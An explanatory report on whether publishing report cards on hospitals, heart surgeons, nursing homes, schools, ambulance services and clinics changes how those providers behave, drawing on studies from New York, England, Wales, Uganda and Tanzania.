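# Do public report cards change how providers behave, and do they need community feedback?

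## What a report card is and how publishing one could change a provider

In research on public services, a report card is a published comparison of providers on the same measures, scored by the same rules. The providers may be hospitals, surgeons, clinics, schools or companies. New York and Pennsylvania adopted cards on hospitals and heart surgeons in the early 1990s, the English government gave health-service organisations between zero and three stars from 2001 to 2005, and many American states require a card for every public school. Outside groups now similarly grade companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Report cards are meant to make weak providers improve by letting everyone see how they compare. Some programmes also organise the people who use the service to discuss the results and press for changes.

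Economists treat report cards as one kind of quality disclosure. In their review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) define quality disclosure as a systematic effort to measure and report quality across a good part of a market. This definition excludes word of mouth and advertising that nobody can verify, though they acknowledge that customer reviews on shopping sites make the distinction between word of mouth and disclosure less clear.

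### The terms, applied to one clinic

J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda* describes the country's rural public clinics (J-PAL is a research network that runs randomised evaluations of anti-poverty programmes). A clinic usually has one medical worker, two nurses and three nursing aides. On a typical day, about half the staff are absent and patients wait more than two hours. Several government departments are responsible for supervising the clinics but rarely do.

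Suppose that, at this clinic and forty others, an outside group measures how long patients wait, how many staff are present on an unannounced visit, and how many young children have their vaccinations. The group could give each clinic its own results and show them to nobody else. This is private feedback, which health researchers usually call audit and feedback. Or it could publish a report card by posting the results for all forty-one clinics on notice boards and reading them out on the radio. If the group does nothing more after that, it has tried publication alone.

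Community participation starts when someone organises residents to meet, monitor the clinic or give it feedback. In an interface meeting, residents and clinic staff agree on changes together.

Real programmes often combine several of these. *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) studies a programme in Uganda that gave the results to both residents and staff, held separate meetings for each group, and then brought them together to agree to a joint plan. If a clinic improves after such a programme, the improvement alone does not show which part caused it.

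### How publication alone could work

In the most familiar account, patients read the card and go to the better clinic, and the worse one improves to win them back. Berwick, James and Coye (2003), in *Connections between quality measurement and improvement*, called this the selection pathway. They were already doubtful about it because the people who could use the data to choose often lack the skill, knowledge or motivation to do so. For the pathway to work, users must see the card, understand it and believe it. They also need another provider to go to, and the one they leave must lose something.

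Each of those conditions can fail separately. Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, note that patients do not always perceive differences in quality between providers, and that distance can leave them without a real choice. In *Citizen perspectives on the use of publicly reported primary care performance information*, Canadian discussion participants saw lack of choice as a major barrier to using ratings of family doctors, even though almost all of them had a doctor. Habit can also limit the effect of ratings. Dranove and Jin describe an estimate that published ratings led only 0.7 percent of retired US federal employees to change health plan. The ratings were worth an estimated $160 or so a year to each person whose decision they affected, and $1.11 per person when averaged across the whole group.

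Losing patients would probably put little pressure on the Ugandan clinic to improve. Residents do have alternatives. In the households that Raffler and colleagues surveyed before their programme began, 45% of those with a condition needing treatment had gone to a government clinic, 17% had gone to a private or charity-run one, and 32% had used a traditional healer or their own remedies. But government clinics are meant to treat people free of charge, so the clinic loses no fee when a patient leaves. With a two-hour queue, the staff may even welcome having fewer patients.

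A report card can change a provider through its reputation, even if no one switches to another provider. Managers dislike seeing their organisation near the bottom of a public list, so they try to improve its position. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, argue that this is the most important way report cards work, and they take the conditions for it from the health researcher Judith Hibbard. The card must rank providers, reach a wide public, be easy to understand, and come out again later so that people can see who has improved. The managers must also care what that public thinks. For the clinic, this might mean the medical worker's standing in the villages where she lives and shops. That could be a strong motive, or hardly one at all if the government posted her there from elsewhere.

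To separate the possible motives for improvement, Hibbard's team compared hospitals with public results, hospitals whose managers received their results privately, and hospitals with no report. The public report ranked 24 hospitals in south central Wisconsin. Those hospitals did significantly more to improve than the ones that received their results privately. Their managers did not expect to lose patients, and a later analysis found that the hospitals had not lost any. These findings count against both user choice and private knowledge as the main motive, at least among those hospitals.

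Still, staff may respond simply to learning how they compare, even if a poor result harms only the provider's opinion of itself. Berwick and colleagues called this the change pathway. It doesn't require anyone outside the organization to see the results, so private feedback should work as well as publication. But staff must accept the measure as fair, mind being below average, and have the means to improve.

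Bevan and Hamblin consider this a weak stimulus, and quote Florence Nightingale's reminder to herself that "reports are not self executive". Some evidence points the other way. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, isolated the part of Pennsylvania's report card that was new to heart surgeons and unrelated to patient demand. The surgeons responded four times as strongly to that information as to profit incentives, though their response could still be small if the response to profit was small. Pennsylvania also published its cards, so some of what looks like private pride may have been concern for standing among colleagues. The review *Methods used to design audit and feedback interventions to change clinical practice* cites a typical gain from private feedback alone of 2.7% in compliance with the desired practice, with the middle half of results running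 from zero to 8.6%.

Regulators and purchasers can also act on a card, and they have powers that patients lack. In England, a health-service organisation with zero stars was publicly named as failing and its chief executive risked losing the job, while one with three stars earned more freedom from central control. In New York, according to a study that Prang and colleagues include, purchasers of care were less likely to contract with heart surgeons whose patients died more often than expected. This requires someone with authority over money or jobs to read the card and be willing to use that authority. At the clinic, that would be the local health officials, who rarely visit.

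The English case shows how hard it is to separate the routes outside an experiment. Bevan and Hamblin attribute the effect of the star ratings to reputational damage, but the same ratings also put chief executives at risk of dismissal. Comparing England with Scotland and Wales, which published no such ranking, cannot separate the effect of embarrassment from the effect of fear of dismissal.

*The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) compared eight major transparency policies and concluded that disclosure works only when both those who disclose the information and those who receive it build it into their everyday decisions. This condition applies whatever the route by which a report card might change a provider. Even an accurate card would not meet it if patients consulted the card only once or managers filed it away.

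### What organised residents could add

For programmes with community participation, Raffler and colleagues distinguish three channels.

Most designers expect report cards to work through citizen pressure. Residents learn together that their clinic does worse than others in the district, so each knows that the others know. At the meetings, they come to see the clinic as partly their responsibility and agree on what to do. They then watch the staff, complain, and confront them at the interface meeting, and the staff work harder or stop diverting drugs.

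Greater use of the service can improve health without any pressure on the provider, even if the care stays the same. At a meeting, people are reminded that the clinic exists, learn what it ought to cost, and may come to trust the nurses somewhat more. More parents then bring children for vaccination, and more sick people come in instead of treating themselves.

The programme may also affect staff directly. When outsiders measure the clinic and present the results, staff may feel watched or ashamed of the comparison. This is the staff-comparison route again, within a programme meant for residents.

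These channels predict different patterns in the data:

| Channel | Monitoring and pressure by residents | Quality of treatment | Use of the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen pressure | Rises | Rises as a result | May rise later, as care improves |
| Greater use | Need not change | Need not change | Rises |
| Direct effect on staff | Need not change | Rises | May rise later, as care improves |

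Health could improve under all three, so a study that measures only health cannot distinguish them. Raffler and colleagues measured each link separately. For pressure, they asked households whether village meetings had discussed the clinic and whether people would find out if a health worker didn't turn up. They asked staff a similar question and whether any resident had reported a worker in the past year. For quality, they recorded waiting times, privacy, drug stocks, and attendance on unannounced visits. For use, they recorded vaccination rates and the share of visits made to the clinic rather than elsewhere. The staff questions matter because workers might improve in anticipation of pressure that never comes, and a survey of residents alone would miss that effect.

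Citizen pressure has a known weakness, the free-rider problem, which the economist Mancur Olson described for collective action in general. Suppose 500 households depend on the clinic. Monitoring the staff properly would take one person a day's work, and the better care that followed would be worth a fifth of a day's work to each household, or 100 days to the whole village. But whoever does the monitoring gives up a full day and gets back only a fifth of one, while every other household gets the same benefit without doing the work. So each household does best by leaving the job to a neighbour, and nobody does it.

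Meetings are supposed to help by dividing up the work and showing who isn't doing their share. Not everyone needs to take part. The average community meeting in the Ugandan programme drew about 100 people, which Raffler and colleagues think should have been enough to monitor a small clinic.

Two further obstacles would remain even if the village organised itself perfectly. First, residents can see a result, such as an empty medicine cupboard, but not its cause. The nurse may have sold the drugs or the national store may not have sent them, and she will blame the store either way. Second, residents usually cannot dismiss or fine anyone, which leaves them little reason to watch. The lack of a penalty looks harder to fix, since better information could at least narrow down the cause.

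### Why providers rarely publish everything themselves

According to one argument, competition would lead providers to reveal their quality voluntarily, so mandatory disclosure and outside ratings should be unnecessary. Dranove and Jin trace this argument to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Imagine clinics whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If none of them publishes its score, patients assume each clinic scores the average, 50, so every clinic above 50 gains by publishing. Once they do, the remaining clinics average 25, so patients lower their guess and clinics between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too. The average of the rest then drops to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst clinic has nothing to gain by publishing, and patients can correctly infer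 its low quality from its silence.

A modest cost of publishing stops the process partway. Suppose the cost is equivalent to 10 points of quality. A clinic with score *q* breaks even when *q* − 10 equals the average score of the clinics below it, which is *q*/2, so *q* is 20. Clinics that score below 20 don't publish.

Cost is only one of eight assumptions that Dranove and Jin list. The argument also requires that:

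- quality has a single dimension, and the provider knows its own;
- providers do not act strategically towards competitors;
- users all want the same thing and will pay something for any improvement in it;
- users know how quality is distributed, and draw the right conclusion from silence.

The clinic does not meet several of these conditions. It has never measured its own waiting times, its patients pay nothing, and some of them care most about distance. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that differences in how users weigh several attributes can alone lead both good and bad firms to withhold information, even when disclosure is free. One reason is that more information can intensify price competition and leave both firms worse off.

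In actual markets, too, many sellers withhold information about quality. Dranove and Jin report that before a US law required nutrition labels, many makers of fattier salad dressings left the fat content off. The fattiest dressings lost sales once the law forced their makers to print it, so shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst when it was missing. Only about half of American health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, disclosed their quality through the national body that assesses them. Some gave that body their data but told it not to publish the data under their name, so the cost of measurement cannot explain their reluctance. A voluntary certificate can even attract the wrong applicants. Websites carrying one well-known privacy seal, whose issuer checked very little, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

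So there is a case for compulsory cards, or for cards by outsiders who do not need permission. But a provider that must publish whatever it finds may decide to look less closely. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects.

### Work that the card does not count

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the other standard objection in a 1991 paper on employees with several tasks. Rewarding the tasks an employer can measure may pull effort away from those it cannot.

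Say the card for the clinic counts waiting times and leaves out the care a nurse takes over a diagnosis. Write *m* for her effort on the measured task and *u* for her effort on the unmeasured one. She gets some satisfaction from each, *V*(*m*) and *V*(*u*), with less from every extra hour. Tiredness, *C*(*m* + *u*), depends on the total and grows faster the longer she works. The card adds a reward *r* for each unit of *m*. She will divide her day so that

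*V*′(*m*) + *r* = *V*′(*u*) = *C*′(*m* + *u*).

The marks denote the benefit or burden of a little more effort. If *r* goes up, she puts more effort into shortening the queue. Her total effort rises, so each extra hour of work is more tiring. An extra hour of careful diagnosis then has to be worth more to justify the effort, so she does less of it. Even if the nurse is neither lazy nor dishonest, patients move through faster and more of them leave with the wrong medicine.

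The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. If doing one makes the other easier, rewarding the first helps both. Attendance is probably like this, since a nurse who comes to work to be counted can also diagnose patients while she is there. So the choice of measures matters as much as the size of the reward, and a weak incentive can be better than a strong one when important unmeasured work competes with the measured work.

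Averages can also skew what a provider spends money on. Dranove and Jin cite work showing that a health plan judged on its average satisfaction score will spend on prevention, which affects most members, and little on cancer care, which is expensive and affects few. That plan still improves part of its service, but a provider that games its score raises it without improving the service it is meant to measure, for example by turning away the sickest patients. Risk adjustment, which corrects a result for how difficult the cases were, reduces the incentive to do this but doesn't remove it.

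### How a study can tell an effect from chance

A clinic's waiting times might fall after a card comes out for reasons unrelated to the card. The government may have hired more nurses, or the clinic may have been first measured in a bad month. Scores based on small numbers are very noisy. Dranove and Jin cite a finding that in American primary schools, where a year group usually has fewer than 100 pupils, the 95% confidence interval around one school's average is as wide as the gap between schools at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Schools at the bottom one year will tend to rise the next even if nothing about them changes. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that rise would look like an effect of the card.

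Adding a control group removes part of the problem. Suppose average waits fall from 120 minutes to 90 in a district with report cards, and from 120 to 100 in a similar district without them. The estimated effect of the cards is the difference between the two falls, which is 10 minutes rather than 30. This estimate assumes that waits would have fallen equally in both districts without the cards, which nobody can observe. The district that adopted cards may have had a more motivated health officer who was already improving the clinics.

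In a randomised trial, chance decides which clinics get the card. Given enough clinics, keen officers and bad months are then spread about equally between the groups, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the programme. Raffler and colleagues randomised 187 clinics within districts, and left out clinics less than 2.5 kilometres apart so that effects would not spill from one to the next. A trial tests the whole package the clinics received, so showing which component mattered requires separate groups for separate components. Its result also comes from one place and time. Trials are the smaller part of the evidence, and only nine of the 45 studies of doctors and hospitals that Prang and colleagues reviewed were experiments.

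A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected a result. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. Raffler and colleagues estimate that their programme raised treatment quality by 0.070 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the scores vary), with an interval from 0.018 to 0.122. The interval excludes zero and lies below 0.2, the conventional mark of a small effect, so the programme very likely improved treatment quality, but only slightly.

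An interval that includes zero may be narrow enough to exclude any useful effect, or so wide that the study is inconclusive. The width depends heavily on the number of clinics, because patients at the same clinic share nurses and their results are therefore not independent. The interval also does not account for bias in the comparison, so a large study of two badly matched districts can give a very precise but wrong estimate.

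## Observational studies of hospital, surgeon and nursing-home ratings

Health researchers have studied New York's report card on heart bypass deaths more than any other. In bypass surgery, a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked artery. The state health department began collecting data on these operations in 1989. It began publishing death rates for each hospital in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published its first figures for hospitals and surgeons in November 1992.

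Both states published risk-adjusted death rates because raw rates would make surgeons who accept the sickest patients look worse. The main dispute about these cards is whether the adjustment was good enough.

### Risk adjustment and what it misses

New York's analysts fitted a statistical model to patient records from across the state. From the risk factors in a patient's record, such as age or diabetes, the model estimates the chance that the patient will die in hospital. The sum of those chances over all of one surgeon's patients is the surgeon's expected number of deaths. The published figure is then

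risk-adjusted rate = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × state average death rate.

Suppose a surgeon sees 200 patients in a year. The model correctly predicts a 2% risk of death for 190 of them. It predicts 10% for the other ten, but the surgeon can tell that they are frailer than their records suggest, and their true risk is 20%. If she operates on everyone, the model predicts 4.8 deaths, 3.8 in the first group and 1 in the second. On average 5.8 patients will die, because two of the ten frail patients will die instead of one. If she turns those ten away, predicted and actual deaths are both 3.8 on average.

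| | Operates on all 200 | Turns the ten away |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Actual deaths, on average | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Ratio | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Published rate, if the state average is 3% | 3.6% | 3.0% |

She is equally skilled in both columns. If the model had predicted 20% for the ten patients, her ratio would be 1.00 either way and she would gain nothing by refusing them. She has an incentive to refuse them because she knows about risks that the model leaves out.

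Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, expect such gaps to be common, since a database may record that a patient has diabetes but not how severe it is. They also think a surgeon could have reason to avoid sick patients even if the model were right on average. With 4.8 expected deaths, one unlucky death adds 0.21 to the ratio, as much as the model's whole error about the ten patients. A surgeon who fears the bottom of the list more than she values the top will avoid that risk. A weak surgeon has a further motive, because good and bad surgeons probably get similar results with fairly healthy patients, so she can hide her weakness by operating mostly on them.

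### Deaths after surgery fell

Hannan and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, followed all 57,187 patients who had a bypass without other heart surgery at the state's 30 bypass hospitals between 1989 and 1992. The share who died in hospital fell from 3.52% to 2.78%, and the risk-adjusted rate fell by 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. Hannan and colleagues believed that the programme of collecting and releasing the data had played a significant role.

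Actual deaths per operation fell by only 21%. The rest of the 41% fall comes from risk adjustment, because patients were recorded as sicker. The published figures imply that expected deaths per operation rose by about a third in three years. New York's surgeons may really have been taking on much harder cases. But hospitals also had a new reason to record every risk factor, since each one raised their expected deaths and so lowered their published rate. More thorough records would make patients look sicker even if their health had not changed. Hannan and colleagues checked that the model predicted deaths well at ten levels of severity, but that check compares predictions with outcomes in the same records, so it cannot rule out a change in how hospitals filled them in.

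The study also had no comparison group, and bypass surgery was getting safer across the country. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* describes research using national records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. Deaths after bypass fell 33% among New York's Medicare patients and 19% nationwide. On those figures, more than half of New York's improvement might have happened without report cards, but the state still improved clearly more than the country as a whole.

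The same research tested a suspicion that New York was improving its numbers by sending difficult patients to other states. The share of New York residents who had a bypass in another state fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. Elderly heart attack patients in New York also became more likely to have the operation after the programme began. So surgeons did not cut back on bypasses overall, though these totals don't show whether the extra operations went to sicker or healthier patients.

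Later data give some support to the idea that starting a programme matters. Hannan's *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* compares regions with public reporting or organised improvement schemes. From 1994 to 1999, risk-adjusted deaths fell significantly in New Jersey, the only region to start its programme in those years, and stayed roughly constant in the others. This would fit a new report card prompting a burst of improvement, but the card could equally have prompted patient selection.

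The studies disagree about whether patients used the New York figures. Bevan and Fasolo (2013), in *Models of governance of public services*, report that people kept going to hospitals that the state had identified as having unusually high death rates. The hospitals still responded, and Bevan and Fasolo quote Mark Chassin, who wrote in 1996 that being publicised as the worst in the state made a hospital more likely to find the resources to fix the problem. Dranove and colleagues, however, cite a study in which highly rated hospitals and surgeons gained market share.

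### Sicker patients did worse

Researchers who credited the card with saving lives studied only patients who had the operation. Dranove and colleagues considered this a serious flaw because surgeons decide whom to operate on. If a card changes those decisions, the patients operated on before its release differ from those operated on afterward.

They therefore studied everyone who might have needed a bypass, using data on 1.77 million elderly Medicare patients admitted with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. Because a heart attack is an emergency, survivors usually go to the nearest hospital whatever a report card contains, so the card should not affect who enters the group. They compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the cards came out with the change in other states over the same years. They measured illness before treatment by how much Medicare had spent on a patient's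 hospital care in the previous year, a figure no surgeon could adjust.

By that measure, surgeons in the two states shifted towards healthier patients. Between 1990 and 1994, prior-year spending on the average bypass patient fell by 7% in New York and Pennsylvania, from $4,850 to $4,511, and barely changed in the rest of the country. Among all heart attack patients, spending rose by about the same proportion in both groups of states. With further controls, report cards were associated with a drop of roughly 4% to 5% in the severity of bypass patients' illness, relative to other states.

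This seems to contradict the finding of Hannan and colleagues that patients were getting sicker. The two studies cover different years and populations, and spending is a crude measure of illness. But Hannan's data came from hospitals that benefited from documenting more risk, while the other study used old bills that were not written with the report card in mind. The bills therefore seem more reliable on the narrow question of whether surgeons changed whom they operated on.

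Dranove and colleagues cite a 1996 survey by Schneider and Epstein in which 63% of heart surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates for bypass because of report cards. Of the cardiologists who referred patients to them, 59% found it harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients.

Report cards had mixed effects on treatment. Heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a bypass within a year, from a base of 13.1%. The entire increase was among people who had not been in hospital the year before. Angioplasty, in which doctors open the artery from inside with a balloon, became less common among the sicker patients. Both groups waited longer for treatment, perhaps because doctors and hospitals needed time to work out who should treat whom.

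Some of that sorting was probably useful. Teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases, took on a larger share of the severely ill. A sick patient who ends up with a more capable surgeon benefits from the report card even if the first surgeon turned him away for selfish reasons.

Overall, though, the sicker patients did worse. Among those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, readmissions for heart failure rose by a little over two percentage points, on a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point, on a base of 5.5%. Deaths in this group rose by 0.8 points assuming New York's card took effect in 1993, when surgeons' names had been published, but did not change significantly assuming it took effect in 1991. Healthier patients gained very little, and hospital spending rose by around 3% to 4%.

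Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards reduced welfare, at least in the short run. They still found harm to sicker patients when they used only three neighbouring states for comparison and when they allowed New York and Pennsylvania to have their own earlier trend. The rise in spending was no longer statistically significant in the neighbouring-state comparison. Because only two states had such cards, the estimates would also include the effects of anything else that changed heart care in those states in the early 1990s. The data cover at most the first four years, before bad surgeons would have had much time to quit or good ones to invest in their skills.

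### Why both findings can be right

When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had a bypass, as earlier researchers had done, they got roughly the same result. Report cards were associated with a fall of about one percentage point in the death rate within a year of the operation. Both groups of researchers agree that deaths fell among bypass patients, but they disagree about why.

If the surgeon with 200 patients turns away the ten frail ones, her death rate after surgery can fall while more of the 200 die. Suppose the frail patients have a 20% chance of dying with surgery and a 30% chance without it. If she operates on all 200, an average of 5.8 die, or 2.9%. If she turns the ten away, an average of 3.8 of the remaining 190 die, or 2.0%. But an average of three of the ten also die, and the report card doesn't count them, so total deaths among the 200 rise from 5.8 to 6.8.

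This doesn't show that surgery stayed as dangerous as before, because surgeons could have improved and become choosier about patients at the same time, and the heart attack study measures only the combined result. The study also covers only some bypass patients. About a quarter of the elderly people who had the operation in 1994 were heart attack patients, so if care improved for the other three quarters, the study would miss most of the benefit.

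Kolstad found that Pennsylvania's surgeons responded more to news about their own performance than to profit. This doesn't establish whether care improved, because a surgeon who dislikes seeing herself below average can either work on her technique or take easier patients.

The design of the card may have caused the problem. New York and Pennsylvania rated an operation that surgeons could decline to perform. Dranove and colleagues suggested instead rating hospitals on everyone who arrives with a given illness, since a hospital cannot easily avoid emergencies. California and Wisconsin had such cards, though based on less detailed data. Dranove and colleagues found no solid evidence that doctors in those states were avoiding the sick, and readmissions for heart failure fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to states without report cards.

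### Hospital Compare

The federal government later published ratings by illness for almost every general hospital in the country. In 2005, the Medicare website Hospital Compare began publishing measures of the process of care for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, such as whether staff gave patients the recommended treatments. It added death rates for the three conditions in 2008.

Ryan and colleagues (2012) used Medicare claims from 2000 to 2008 to estimate the site's effect on deaths within thirty days. Death rates were already dropping before the site existed (American Medical News, 2012), so the researchers used three conditions that the site did not report as a comparison. Formulary Watch lists these as stroke, bleeding in the digestive tract and hip fracture.

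Against that standard, publication did not change deaths from heart attack or pneumonia, and it modestly reduced deaths from heart failure. Ryan and colleagues judged the overall effect on mortality to be minimal. That effect came from improvement within hospitals, and Ryan told Formulary Watch that patients had not responded by choosing better hospitals.

The comparison would understate the benefit if hospitals that improved their heart care also improved their stroke care, because the method counts any shared gain as part of the background trend. Because the data end in 2008, the study mostly tests whether publishing process measures saves lives. If those measures have only a small effect on survival, hospitals might follow them more closely without their patients living longer.

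Joynt, Orav and colleagues (2016) compared mortality trends from 2005 to 2007, when Medicare published only process measures, with trends from 2008 to 2012, when it also published death rates. According to Medical Xpress (2016), they did not find better outcomes for any of the three conditions. The researchers suggested that the benefits might take longer to appear. That is possible, but eight years is a long time for a hospital to take to respond to a bad rating.

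Rating an illness instead of an operation removes one way of cheating but doesn't create a reason to improve. Hospital Compare posted figures for over 3,000 hospitals on a website. In New York in 1991, a hospital administrator could find his hospital near the bottom of a list of 30 and get calls from local reporters. This difference in exposure may explain why the New York report card provoked a strong reaction and Hospital Compare hardly any, although the two also differ in period, measures and method.

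### Nursing homes that report on themselves

Since 2008, Medicare has also rated nursing homes from one to five stars. The overall rating starts from government inspections and adds scores for staffing and residents' health. At first, the homes supplied the staffing figures and most of the health data, so a home could gain stars by overstating how many nurses it had as well as by hiring more.

Other records can reveal this sort of gaming. Homes have to pay their staff, so payroll data show who was at work, and Medicare began using them for the staffing score in 2018. Researchers who compared homes' own reports with the bills hospitals sent Medicare for treating residents' falls found that many serious falls were missing from the reports. Payroll records and hospital bills can also contain errors, but homes have less to gain from falsifying them to improve a rating.

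If nursing homes supply the data for their own ratings, a rise in scores after publication might reflect better care, better paperwork or false reporting. Studies of the effect on residents therefore need an outcome that the homes do not report, such as hospital admission or death.

### English and Welsh hospitals and ambulances

Bevan and Wilson (2013), in *Does ‘naming and shaming’ work for schools and hospitals?*, compared England with Wales and argued that naming and shaming had worked in England. The two countries ran their health services and schools in similar ways until Wales gained its own government at the end of the 1990s. England then began giving hospitals star ratings and kept publishing exam results for every secondary school. Wales never gave its hospitals star ratings, and it stopped publishing school tables in 2001.

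Long waits for planned hospital treatment were a chronic problem in England and Wales, and both health services were receiving large increases in funding. Bevan and Fasolo report that between 2000 and 2003, the proportion of patients waiting more than a year for admission fell in England but nowhere else in the United Kingdom. English hospitals met targets for a maximum wait of 12 months by April 2003 and nine months by April 2004. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009), a statistical analysis that Bevan and Fasolo cite, found that Wales did worse than England even after allowing for where each started in 2000.

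However, England also set much stricter waiting-time targets than Wales. By December 2005, the waits for a specialist and for admission could last a combined nine months in England, compared with three years in Wales. The comparison therefore captures the effects of harder targets as well as those of the ratings and the threat of dismissal.

The average wait does not show the harm to some patients. *The success of 'naming and shaming'*, the University of Bristol's summary of Bevan and Wilson's paper, reports that hospitals concentrated on people who were about to breach the target for that year or the next, to the detriment of patients who had been waiting for much less time. This can be reasonable when two patients need the same operation, but a hospital following the target would also put someone about to pass the 12-month mark ahead of someone in greater pain who joined the list last month.

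Ambulance services provide a cleaner test because speed matters more than almost anything else in their work. England, Wales and Scotland all had a target for ambulances to reach 75% of possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 2001, only one English service met it, and many reached fewer than half of these calls in time. England introduced star ratings for ambulance services in 2002, and by 2003 every English service had met or nearly met the target. In Wales and Scotland, nearly half of these patients could still expect to wait longer than eight minutes.

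When Welsh ambulances missed the target, the Welsh government lowered it to 65% from April 2004 and to 60% a year later. In England, a service at 65% would have received zero stars, and missing the target led to public criticism and a sacking.

The response times may be partly unreliable. According to an account by the LSE (the London School of Economics, where Bevan worked), his colleagues at the English health inspectorate found signs of gaming by hospitals and ambulance services. However, the differences between the countries are so large that gaming would have had to be very widespread to produce them all. The same account reports that Bevan helped to develop the star ratings while on secondment to the inspectorate, so he was evaluating a system he had helped to build. That does not discredit his research, some of which he did with people who had no such role.

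### Wales stops publishing school results

The school comparison partly separates the effect of shame from that of fear of dismissal because, as Bevan and Fasolo point out, British ministers could not sack the head of a failing school.

From 1992 to 2001, the government published the exam results of every secondary school in England and Wales. Newspapers ranked the schools by the share of pupils who got at least five good passes at GCSE, the exams that pupils take at 16. In July 2001, the Welsh government announced that it would stop publishing the results. Pupils still sat the same exams, inspectors still visited schools, and parents could still state a preference for a school.

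*A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2013) used Wales's decision to stop publishing school league tables to study what happens when a report card disappears. The effect of league tables is usually hard to isolate because governments introduce them in the same reform as tests, targets and sanctions. Wales left most of the other measures in place when it removed the tables.

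The researchers paired each Welsh school with a very similar one in England. According to the University of Bristol, they matched schools on pupils' earlier attainment, neighbourhood poverty and school funding. They then compared the progress of pupils at each pair of schools before and after the change. The timing helped because Welsh pupils had already sat their 2001 exams when the announcement came, so their teachers had expected the results to be published. The later group consisted of pupils who had chosen their GCSE courses after the announcement.

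An earlier version of the paper, Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), estimated that after the tables ended, the share of Welsh pupils with five good passes fell by 3.4 percentage points per school relative to England. The average pupil lost 1.92 grades across all subjects, which is like getting a D instead of a C in two of them. This loss is 0.23 standard deviations of the differences between schools, or 0.086 standard deviations of the much larger differences between individual pupils. The researchers consider it sizeable and compare it with optimistic estimates of what a school could gain by cutting class sizes by about 30%.

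The whole fall came from schools below the top quarter of the league tables. This is what one would expect if the tables worked through fear of embarrassment, since schools near the top have little to fear from the next edition. The effect was also similar in areas where schools competed for pupils and areas where they didn't. Funding in England and Wales follows the pupil, so local competition should have mattered more if the tables had worked mainly by moving children to better schools.

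Burgess and colleagues checked whether the tables had merely encouraged schools to game the ranking by measuring grades that the newspapers did not use to rank schools. These grades fell in Wales by a similar amount, which is evidence against the idea that schools had just been pushing borderline pupils over the five-pass line. But the grades came from the same exams, and the researchers acknowledge that a school freed from the tables might shift its attention from test scores to a broader education. If Welsh teachers did so, benefits that the study did not measure offset some of the loss in grades.

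In six years of data, Burgess and colleagues found no systematic change in how pupils were distributed among Welsh schools, by ability or family background, after Wales ended league tables. Schools should have become more mixed if league tables increase segregation by attracting better-off families to the top schools, as critics often argue.

Parents in Wales could still get a single school's results from its prospectus, so researchers checked which schools chose to publicize theirs. In Cardiff, 12 of 17 secondary schools published their latest results on a website or in an annual report. The five that didn't had significantly lower scores than the local average. All ten schools in the English city of Newcastle published theirs, but only six of 16 did in Plymouth, and all six were above average. Under the unravelling argument from economics, nearly every school should publish, because parents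 will assume the worst of those that don't. Many schools in Cardiff and Plymouth didn't, even though the government had already paid for the measurement and they only had to copy out a number.

The study's weak point is that a single government made the decision. The analysis included hundreds of schools, but anything else the Welsh government did after 2001 could have affected all the schools in Wales. Wales also changed some of its less important tests for younger children around the same time. To check for a general decline, Burgess and colleagues also used data on primary schools, which had seen no equivalent change in publication, and they describe the result as robust.

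According to the University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice*, Wales reversed the policy in 2011, partly because of the attention these findings had received. The university has an interest in presenting its research as influential.

### Tanzania's star ratings

Tanzania introduced ratings in a health system where many clinics lacked basic supplies and supervision, whereas England's star ratings put pressure on managers who already had funding. In 2015 Tanzania's health ministry launched the Star Rating Assessment, which gives each primary care facility zero to five stars. The first round covered 6,993 public and private facilities, from village dispensaries to small hospitals, and the second, in 2017 and 2018, covered 7,289.

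Assessors inspected each facility, reviewed its records and conducted interviews. As *Assessment of health facility quality improvements, United Republic of Tanzania* explains, they looked both at what a facility had, such as medicines and equipment, and at what its staff did, such as whether they followed clinical guidelines. Patients' experience counted too. The scores fell into four domains:

- management and staff performance;
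- service charters and accountability to the public;
- the safety and condition of the building;
- the quality of care.

A facility's lowest-scoring domain determines its number of stars. According to *Development and upgrading of public primary healthcare facilities with essential surgical services*, a facility that scores below 20% in any domain gets zero stars. This rule stops a clinic from making up for dangerous care with a tidy building. It also gives managers a reason to fix the worst domain and neglect the others until one of them becomes the worst.

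A third of facilities got zero stars in the first round. Each one then received an improvement plan based on its results, and the government held staff and local leaders accountable for carrying it out. By the second round, three quarters of facilities had improved, according to *Mechanisms for stimulating facility quality improvement*.

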